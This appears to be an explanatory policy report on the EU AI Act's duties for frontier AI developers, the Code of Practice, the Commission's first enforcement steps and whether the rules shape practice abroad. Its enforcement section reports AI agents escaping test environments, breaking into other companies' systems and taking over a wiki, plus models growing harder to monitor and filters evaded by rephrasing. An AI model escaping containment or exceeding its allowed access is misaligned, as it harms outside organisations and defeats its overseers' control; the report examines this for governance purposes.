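Suppose that on 1 June 2026, a company that has signed the Code approves a training run of 3×10^26 operations, 30 times the threshold. Training begins on 1 July and lasts 90 days, and the model goes on sale in the EU on 1 December. In February 2027, criminals use the model to break into an insurer's computers and steal customer records.

| Date | Event | Document due | Rule |
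|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Company approves the training run | Notification to the Commission by 15 June, with the estimate of computation | Article 52 |
| 13 July | Four weeks after a notification sent on 15 June | Approved safety framework, with a copy to the AI Office by 20 July | Code |
| July to September | Training | Internal records of the lighter tests | Code |
| October and November | Full risk assessment, including outside evaluation | Evaluators' reports, for inclusion in the Model Report | Article 55; Code |
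| 1 December | Release | Model Report to the AI Office | Code |
| 1 December | Release | Technical documentation, information for customers, copyright policy and public summary of training content | Article 53 |
| 10 February 2027 | Company learns that its model was used in the theft | Initial incident report by 15 February | Article 55; Code |
| 15 March | Incident still unresolved | Intermediate report, then another at least every four weeks | Code |
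| 1 April | Company resolves the incident | Final report by 31 May | Code |
| 1 June | Six months after release | Updated Model Report, if this is still among the company's most capable models and has changed | Code |
| 1 December | A year after release | Assessment of whether the framework is adequate and the company has followed it | Code |

The notification comes first. At a steady pace, training would pass 10^25 operations at the end of the third day, so even a company that failed to foresee this would have to notify the Commission by mid-July. The AI Office would then know about the model more than four months before customers did.

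The AI Office might not see the full case for releasing the model until the day of release. The Code requires the company to submit its Model Report by then, but the company does not need approval to release the model, whereas a drugmaker needs a regulator's approval to sell a medicine. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, on 22 December in this example. The company must still send an interim version at once, with its reasons for going ahead.

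The October tests could change the schedule. If they showed the model could break into well-defended networks unaided, and the company's framework required stronger safeguards for that level of capability, the company would have to add those safeguards and repeat the assessment. It might postpone the launch or offer the model only to vetted customers.

The initial incident report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The analysis of causes can come later. If the criminals had irreversibly disrupted a power grid instead of stealing records, the initial report would have been due by 12 February. The company would also have to reassess the risk and update its Model Report if it had justified the release by claiming that its filters would block such attacks, and the criminals had got past them by rephrasing their requests.

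The public would see much less of this than the AI Office would. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

### Changes during drafting

The drafters produced three drafts of the Code before the final version of 10 July 2025. They described the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as an effort to clarify the text, add essential detail and make the burden more proportionate. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, kept the Code's objectives but revised its commitments and measures after comments on the second draft.

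The list of four compulsory risks appears to have been in place by the third draft. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy from an American organisation that tests frontier models, drew mainly on that draft and covers the same four. Later changes seem to have made the safety chapter lighter and the copyright chapter stricter. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. The final copyright chapter replaced promises of "best efforts" with unqualified commitments, according to *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide from the law firm Freshfields.

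De Champris still called the final Code overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. But a group of members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, argued in a letter that IAPP quotes that the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. They also objected that most developers had reportedly received the full text of the final draft, while Parliament had no say on significant changes to it.

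The safety chapter contains some specific instructions, such as encrypting model parameters with at least 256-bit security. But a company may replace any of the listed security measures with another that achieves the same objective, and it sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The complaint that the rules are too prescriptive is therefore more accurate about the paperwork than about safety decisions. The lawmakers' complaint has some basis because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but discrimination and privacy are not among the four risks that companies must assess. A company examines them in depth only if it considers them systemic.

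AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code still improved on what companies were already doing. The Code requires them to consider specific types of risk, and to look at a model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its abilities.

### What the rules leave open

Most of the relevant developers have signed the voluntary Code. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the others are expected to report how they intend to comply. They can propose different tests or incident procedures, which the AI Office must judge without the Code as an agreed standard.

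Signatories also have wide discretion, because the Code requires them to justify their risk limits but does not set those limits. A company may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". Two companies with identical test results could both follow the procedure, yet one might release its model while the other held it back. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, with fines available, but it has no numerical limit to cite.

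The requirement to keep up with the state of the art constrains this discretion most. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. If one laboratory finds a much better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, the others may have to adopt it or something as good. EU law thus gives legal force to safety norms that develop elsewhere, including in American companies. The effect is less clear if the leading companies all drop a burdensome practice. Outside researchers could still show that the practice works, but the AI Office would find it harder to require something that no developer does.

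A model released in June 2025 and still on sale in October 2026 can lawfully lack the documents in the table, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. This probably matters less at the frontier, where developers replace their leading models quickly. Older models can have a longer effect through the Code, because a company may use a model released before the Code's publication as a safe point of comparison, even if that model never went through the Code's assessment. The company must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model that is no more capable and no riskier than the older one then needs no outside evaluation. The model in the example could not use this exemption if it was materially more capable than its predecessors.

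Incident reporting also has gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of EU and Californian rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. The Code narrows the first gap slightly, because near misses can oblige a company to review its framework or update its Model Report, and patterns of near misses belong in reports on serious incidents. But if the insurer's staff had stopped the criminals before they did any damage, the company would not have had to file an incident report.

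Lawyers also disagree about how far the duties apply before release. The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and Article 52 can require notification before training ends. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that trains a powerful model in California and uses it only for its own research could argue that it owes the AI Office at most a notification.

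## Has the EU enforced these duties?

By early December 2026, the European Commission had used only the mildest of its formal powers over GPAI developers, the request for information. It had not announced any model evaluations, orders to change or withdraw a model, or fines. The Commission had held these powers for only four months, but it had serious cases to apply them to from the start, because AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organisations' computers in the months before the powers began.

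### From a letter to a fine

The AI Office normally holds technical compliance dialogues with a company first and uses its formal powers only if these are not sufficient. The European Commission calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" on its help page for the AI Act. They began in 2025, so developers had been explaining their practices to the AI Office for about a year before it could fine them.

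The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers don't show whether the company complies, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a danger to the EU as a whole, even if the company's paperwork is in order.

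Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can obey a recall by cutting off European customers, but nobody can retrieve downloaded copies of an open model.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion is therefore €1.2 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

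These steps are in order of severity, but the Commission can skip some. It can fine a company for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the safety duties, so a developer cannot lower it by hiding a dangerous test result.

### The scientific panel

Scientists outside the Commission can also prompt it to act. In June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model not yet in the systemic-risk category belongs there.

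According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue an alert by simple majority, and the alert must give the relevant facts, the reasons for concern and the developer's contact details. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model, demand corrective measures or designate the model as a systemic-risk model, but it does not have to do any of these. A third of the members, or 20 if all the seats are filled, can also authorise the panel to seek information about a model.

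Most of the experts are academics. The European Commission says they serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and sign confidentiality declarations. The panel's founding regulation also calls for them to declare their interests publicly. The alert gives them some independence from the Commission's political calculations, because they can put a warning on record that the Commission would then have to act on or disregard.

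The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. It also discussed AI systems that help build better ones, and whether people can still monitor what new models are doing. It has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes those questions but mentions no alert.

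### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. Tech Policy Press described the break-in as the first reported case of an autonomous AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by 31 July, when officials told reporters they were in talks with the two companies, according to The Financial Express. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies.

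Two other OpenAI incidents raised doubts about whether the company was meeting its duty to report. In May, its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it.

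OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission then said that the company had filed an incident report, but a spokesman would not say when. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring and the Act requires reports "without undue delay". If OpenAI filed the report only after the case became public, the AI Office learned little from it that had not already been published.

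Fortune (2026) reported at the time that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European duty could therefore have given a regulator information that companies were free to withhold in the United States.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, but published accounts disagree about their date, legal force and subject.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and Mätzler dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents GPAI developers in their dealings with the AI Office, he knows the letters' title, and the 29th was a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, mentioned only the month when she described the requests to Portuguese journalists.

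The companies had to answer the August letters, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The letters went to them as developers of models, and the Commission can fine a model developer for ignoring a request. Virkkunen had also told a member of the European Parliament that such requests would "become mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe. "Simple" probably describes the form of the letter. When the AI Office supervises an AI application, by contrast, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. The AI Office must then adopt a formal decision to compel an answer.

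The AI Office appears to have sent two sets of letters. One concerned safety, and two speeches by Virkkunen quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) support this. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. In Dublin five days later, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

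The other set of letters concerned copyright and training content. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. Later news reports merged the two sets. The Swiss site cash.ch, for example, said the letters to more than 30 companies were about both copyright and safety risks.

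Mätzler writes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties, which suggests that some companies had to answer on both subjects. But only they have those duties, so probably not all of the 30 or more companies had to explain how they contain dangerous models.

Some leading developers may have received no safety letter in August. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out companies it had recently been in close dialogue with, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). By November she was describing the recipients as all the main AI companies, and she said they had all replied.

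### The October reports and the November questions

On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen named neither company in her speech in Dublin that day.

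These may not have been new requests. The topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those of the August letters, so Euronews may have been the first to link those letters to the two companies. "Investigating" may also overstate how far the Commission had gone. In November, Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that it was also possible to open investigations.

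The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. It asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU had been affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. It also asked which models were responsible, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises an article by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

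Virkkunen disclosed the new questions in Lisbon a few days later. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she explained that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents as the Act requires, she said yes. Her answer seems to conflict with the Commission's earlier acknowledgement that OpenAI had filed no report about RubyGems.

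Her admission exposes a weakness in the system. The AI Office depends on developers to tell it what happens inside their laboratories, and a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed. A company that does notice one may still not report it because it believes the Act does not cover tests.

On 2 December the Commission also sent requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026), so they were not enforcement of the GPAI duties.

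### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development of an AI model before it reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, concluded that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They said this left Europeans "unprotected", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in The New Indian Express. Constantin reports that lawyers also read the exemption as excluding tests from the Act.

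The Act's design supports this view. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. Under such laws, a toymaker may build a dangerous prototype as long as it does not sell it. The strongest penalties also depend on the model being on the market, since ordering a company to withdraw a model it never released achieves nothing. Gori said there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, but he did not claim that it has none.

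The Commission has given two different answers about when the law applies. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of a model's main training run until the developer retires it. On that reading, OpenAI had to manage the risks of its models during the July test whether or not they escaped. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave AFP a narrower answer, saying the law can be enforced from the testing phase onwards if a provider experiences "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market".

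The broader claim has some support in the text, because Article 55 covers risks from development and Article 52 can require notification before training ends. A duty to manage development risks would be of little use if it began only after development ended. But these articles can be reconciled with the exemption if they mean that a company selling a model in Europe must have managed the risks of developing it, while a company that never releases a model has few or no duties. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, takes a similar view. He told AFP that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and that the recent incidents happened during testing.

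Regnier's version is more intuitive but harder to find in the text. The exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, not on where it causes harm. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A developer that meant to keep its agents in a simulation was not running that kind of trial, even if an agent got into another company's servers. The Commission could reply that the exemption protects testing, and that an attack on an outsider's computers is no longer a test.

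Even if its narrower argument succeeds, the Commission would still have to show an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company, although people in Europe use it. This may be one reason the November letters included a question about whether the incidents had affected the EU.

The dispute matters less for models already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only tests that take place before a model reaches the market. Although Benifei complained about the testing phase, he told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, evaluate them and ultimately recall dangerous ones from the EU market. The dispute remains for models that have never been on the market, which will include a frontier developer's newest and least understood systems.

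Pandit thinks market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a company can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Regulators could also specify which safeguards they might require after an incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has solved the problem. A company probably uses similar containment practices for released and unreleased models, so the Commission could press for better ones through released models without first winning the argument about unreleased ones.

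The four lawmakers linked the gap to the EU's decision to drop its AI liability proposal. Pandit also regretted the lack of liability rules and told AFP that if a developer sells a model and it then hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible. Gori saw a difficulty with the surviving Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. A court would then have to decide whether the developer's good intentions are enough or whether to examine what it did to prevent the escape. EU laws on cybersecurity and data protection still apply.

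### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office has few people for this work. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe, citing an answer from Virkkunen, reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AFP later put the total at around 125. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is four times the number Virkkunen gave for AI safety, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. Benifei and Pandit both told AFP that the office needs more staff and technical expertise.

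Some of the missing information could come from sources other than the companies' own reports. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints, and companies that build products on other developers' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. An employee who has seen an unreported escape could help the AI Office more than another questionnaire, which only collects what the company knows and is willing to write down.

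Getting access to models may be harder than hiring staff. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could test Anthropic's Mythos model only after months of negotiation, because the American government had heavily restricted the model's distribution abroad. An anonymous European official said this could happen again. The Commission can now demand access and fine a company that refuses, but American export controls might forbid the company to comply. Threatening to ban a model from the European market would also have little force if the American government does not allow the company to sell it there.

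AFP reports doubts in Brussels about whether the Commission is willing to confront companies that are mostly American, because its earlier investigations have already angered Washington. In a November open letter, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and another group, CeSIA, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed the letter. The signatories also wanted the EU to develop its own means of checking what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

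Regnier told AFP that the rules were "fully fit for purpose". As evidence, the Commission said the rules had already forced AI companies to give regulators information, but Regnier declined to say what the companies had provided.

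## Did the EU rules change what AI companies do outside Europe?

EU law has changed what developers tell a European regulator about models they build in California, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how they test, secure or release those models for customers outside Europe. Most large developers signed the Code of Practice, but several had published safety frameworks before drafting of the Code began, and the documents most likely to show a change go to the AI Office, not the public.

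### When one version costs less than two

Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a developer extends a European rule to other markets when doing so costs less, in running costs and lost sales, than building, testing and maintaining a separate version.

The table gives three examples. The costs are invented and cover one year.

| Rule in Europe | Cost of extending it worldwide | Cost of a separate version | Cheaper choice |
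|---|---|---|---|
| Write a detailed report on the model's risks | €3 million | €0.2 million | Report only in Europe |
| Train the model to refuse help with biological weapons | €25 million | €45 million | One model worldwide |
| Train the model to refuse all questions about hacking | €120 million | €45 million | Two models |

A developer can easily keep the risk report within Europe because it only has to go to one regulator. Sharing the report everywhere would require more legal checks and might lead to lawsuits from readers.

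Outside Europe, keeping the model trained to refuse help with biological weapons costs the developer €5 million a year and loses it €20 million in sales, mostly to biologists whose harmless questions the model refuses. Building a second model without this training would cost €15 million, and maintaining it would cost another €30 million. The developer therefore sells the safer model to everyone. It would not do the same with a model that refused all questions about hacking, because security companies outside Europe would take €120 million in business elsewhere.

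Postponing the rule on biological weapons could change the result, because a developer that has not yet paid to develop the training, at a cost of €40 million in this example, could save that money too. The EU did not postpone its duties for frontier models, so its retreat could have the same effect there only if developers came to expect that nobody would enforce those duties.

Developers can also launch late in Europe, or not at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, examined 375 large language models and found that 11% had reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK. Its paper, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The paper came out in June 2026, before the Commission could fine GPAI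 developers, so the causes of delay may since have changed. But the other 89% reached the EU on time, which suggests that developers usually prefer complying with EU rules to giving up European customers.

### The dispute over frontier models

J. Christoph argued in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (April 2026) that companies can split AI compliance by market more easily than privacy compliance. To meet the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, an AI developer can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the documents that come with it. A customer in Germany gets a full risk assessment, while a customer in Ohio gets whatever American law requires. The second set of paperwork costs little compared with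 the model, which the developer has already paid for.

M. V. Iradukunda had reached a different conclusion in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. The article argued that companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures all apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

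The two disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing the risks of these models may eventually require changes to the models themselves. EU requirements could then influence developers everywhere, but only if the EU specifies them early enough. A developer that learns of a requirement after training may find it cheaper to add a filter for European users than to retrain the model.

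The EU has handled timing better for frontier models than for high-risk applications. Frontier developers have had the final Code since July 2025, while makers of hiring software are still waiting for technical standards. Christoph warned that companies without guidance build separate compliance systems for each jurisdiction, which are expensive to unify later.

Some of the Code's measures are also more likely than others to spread beyond Europe. Security measures are the hardest to confine to Europe, because developers keep copies of the same model in data centres in several countries. Protecting only the copy in Dublin would be pointless if a thief could steal the same model from Virginia.

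Testing is also hard to limit to one market. A developer that tests whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent learns something about the model it sells to Americans too. But it could release the model in the United States first and finish the European tests later, so the benefit to Americans depends on the developer launching in both markets at the same time.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can place filters around the model that check each question and answer. Training changes the model for everyone unless the developer makes a second version, but a filter can depend on where the user's account is registered. The Code accepts both kinds of safeguard, which weakens Iradukunda's argument that having different safeguards in different regions always requires an expensive second model.

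A developer can easily make different release decisions for different markets. A signatory must hold a model back if its risks are unacceptable, but the Commission can only keep the model off the European market. The AI Act would not stop the developer from selling it elsewhere. American law might, or the embarrassment of having to explain why it was selling Americans a model it considered too dangerous for Europeans.

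Companies already make separate products and documents for Europe when it suits them. Some made Europe-only versions of their products under earlier EU rules, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, as Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. The EU rules are therefore most likely to affect people outside Europe through security and testing, which are also the hardest practices for outsiders to observe.

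### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says the signatories include most of the companies that matter. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A think tank called interface expected regulators to examine those alternatives more closely, which gives companies a practical reason to sign even if they dislike the Code.

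xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach.

A company that signs the Code tells the Commission how it intends to comply with European law, but makes no promise to customers outside Europe. Signatures could still matter elsewhere if governments, investors or other developers came to treat the Code as a minimum standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might indicate the practices that shape global expectations of frontier developers.

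xAI's choice is a clue to how much the safety chapter demanded. The company accepted duties on biological weapons and loss of control but rejected the rules on copyright. This may reflect its stated support for AI safety. It may also mean that the safety chapter asked for little that developers had not already promised, in which case its signatories had little to change.

### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

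Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice appeared in November 2024, so the Code cannot be the reason they wrote these frameworks. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and developers may have written frameworks partly to head off stricter laws, but that motive would apply to laws in any country.

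*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily. It was published on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code. If a practice was already in place by then, finding it in a company's framework a year later is not evidence that the Code led the company to adopt it.

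Companies also helped to write the Code. OpenAI and Google applied to join the working groups, and Amazon offered its expertise, according to The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act*. Some of the overlap therefore probably comes from American practice entering European law. In July 2025, AI Frontiers predicted influence in the other direction, with the Code pushing frontier developers towards safer practices.

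A practice that a company adopted only after the Code required it would be better evidence for that prediction. Manipulation is a useful example because developers had treated it inconsistently. In September 2025, two months after the final Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, Google DeepMind added it to its framework. The timing is consistent with EU influence, and Google had signed the Code. But Google may simply have added manipulation because its researchers had been studying it and now had a way to test for it.

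In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its framework and said it would handle the subject through other policies. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, published a month earlier, appears to have included manipulation among the risks that companies would have to assess. OpenAI later signed the Code, and so accepted a duty to assess a risk close to the one it had dropped. A company's public framework can therefore omit a risk that the company must still assess for the AI Office.

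As evidence, system cards have a similar problem. They are public reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, which developers usually issue at release. They also predate the Code, since OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The Code's equivalent, the Model Report, goes to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. If the Code led a developer to run an extra test for cyberattacks, the result might appear only in the Model Report. Someone comparing system cards from 2024 and 2026 could miss that test, or credit the Code with one the company added for its own reasons.

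Readers outside Europe benefit more directly when the Act requires a public document, such as a summary of training content, because anyone can read it online. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 such summaries around the time the Commission's enforcement powers began and found 20 still missing, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models.

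Earlier in 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* criticized some companies for publishing only a paragraph or two about their training data. The article suggested that they were taking advantage of the year in which the disclosure duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it. If so, the duty had limited effect even in Europe until fines were close, which weakens the case that companies will follow EU rules in places where nobody can fine them.

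Anthropic plans to watermark text from future Claude models to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers do not notice but software can detect. Developers usually add it as the model writes, so Anthropic could in principle switch it off for users outside Europe. But the Act can apply to AI output used in the EU, even if someone in Chicago generated it and emailed it to a colleague in Paris. Marking all text may be simpler than tracking where it is used. If Anthropic does mark all text, this will be a de facto Brussels effect, though on transparency and not on dangerous capabilities.

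### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is a test of whether EU law can preserve a safety norm. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

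EU law did not prevent the change. Anthropic had signed the Code, and the duties on systemic-risk models had applied for six months. But the Code lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk and does not require a public promise to pause. The Commission also could not yet impose fines.

The Code may still limit what Anthropic does under the new policy. Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards were easy to get round. If a rival was about to release a similar model, Anthropic's own policy might now allow Anthropic to continue. Under the Code, Anthropic would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable.

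Anthropic could argue that its model would add little danger once the rival's was available. The AI Office might disagree, because a second model gives criminals another chance to find weak safeguards. The Code therefore requires Anthropic to justify continuing when its old policy would have required it to stop.

Norms that companies write for themselves can therefore weaken while EU law stays the same. The change is weak evidence that the EU's retreat caused it. The Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus three months before version 3.0, but the proposal did not reduce Anthropic's safety duties. Semafor cited competition with other developers, which would have been just as strong if the EU had kept every deadline.

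### What company disclosures measure

A Thomson Reuters Foundation study appears to show that the Act has much more influence abroad. The Foundation collected more than 100,000 data points on 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the Act in their governance disclosures, 47% were headquartered outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Euronews, July 2026).

The Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU, so an American software company with German customers may have to comply. The article includes this fact, but its opening claim that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act is misleading. Many of the 47% could be citing a law that binds them, which in Greenleaf's terms is extraterritorial application rather than voluntary adoption.

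The percentage also represents few companies. Only 13% of the sample had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act, which comes to roughly 205 companies. About 96 of them, or 3% of the whole sample, were based outside the EU, and about 34 of those 96 (35%) were American. The Foundation called the effect visible and significant, but "not yet broad-based".

Companies outside the EU that cited the Act may well govern AI better than others. They did better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. But the Act may not be the reason, since companies that already take AI governance seriously are also more likely to mention a major law about it. Practical checks were rare across the whole sample. Only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

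The sample covers many industries, from finance to healthcare, and the study mostly measures how companies govern the AI they use, so a bank can score well without having trained a model. The Foundation says that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the Code to keep their access to the European market. This doesn't show that they test their models differently for customers outside Europe.

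A company may also mention the Act only to warn investors about it. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* describes American companies that listed the law as a risk in their 10-Ks, the annual reports they file with the US financial regulator. Jones, of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, told the outlet that companies read one another's 10-Ks. Wording about the Act can therefore spread between companies without any change in how they build or use AI. A simple count of citations would also include Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

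The study was also badly timed for judging the retreat. Hajdari still gave August 2026 as the deadline for complying with the high-risk rules, although negotiators had agreed in May to postpone them. Some companies may have written their policies for the old deadline, and the survey doesn't show whether they kept those policies once the date moved to December 2027.

Tao and colleagues studied the privacy policies of a more relevant group of companies, 11 providers of language models including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. For most of the providers, they recovered old policies from an internet archive, 74 versions in all. They compared each version with the next, sentence by sentence, and sorted the 3,463 edits by subject. Two of the researchers labelled the edits by hand and agreed in 92.8% of cases.

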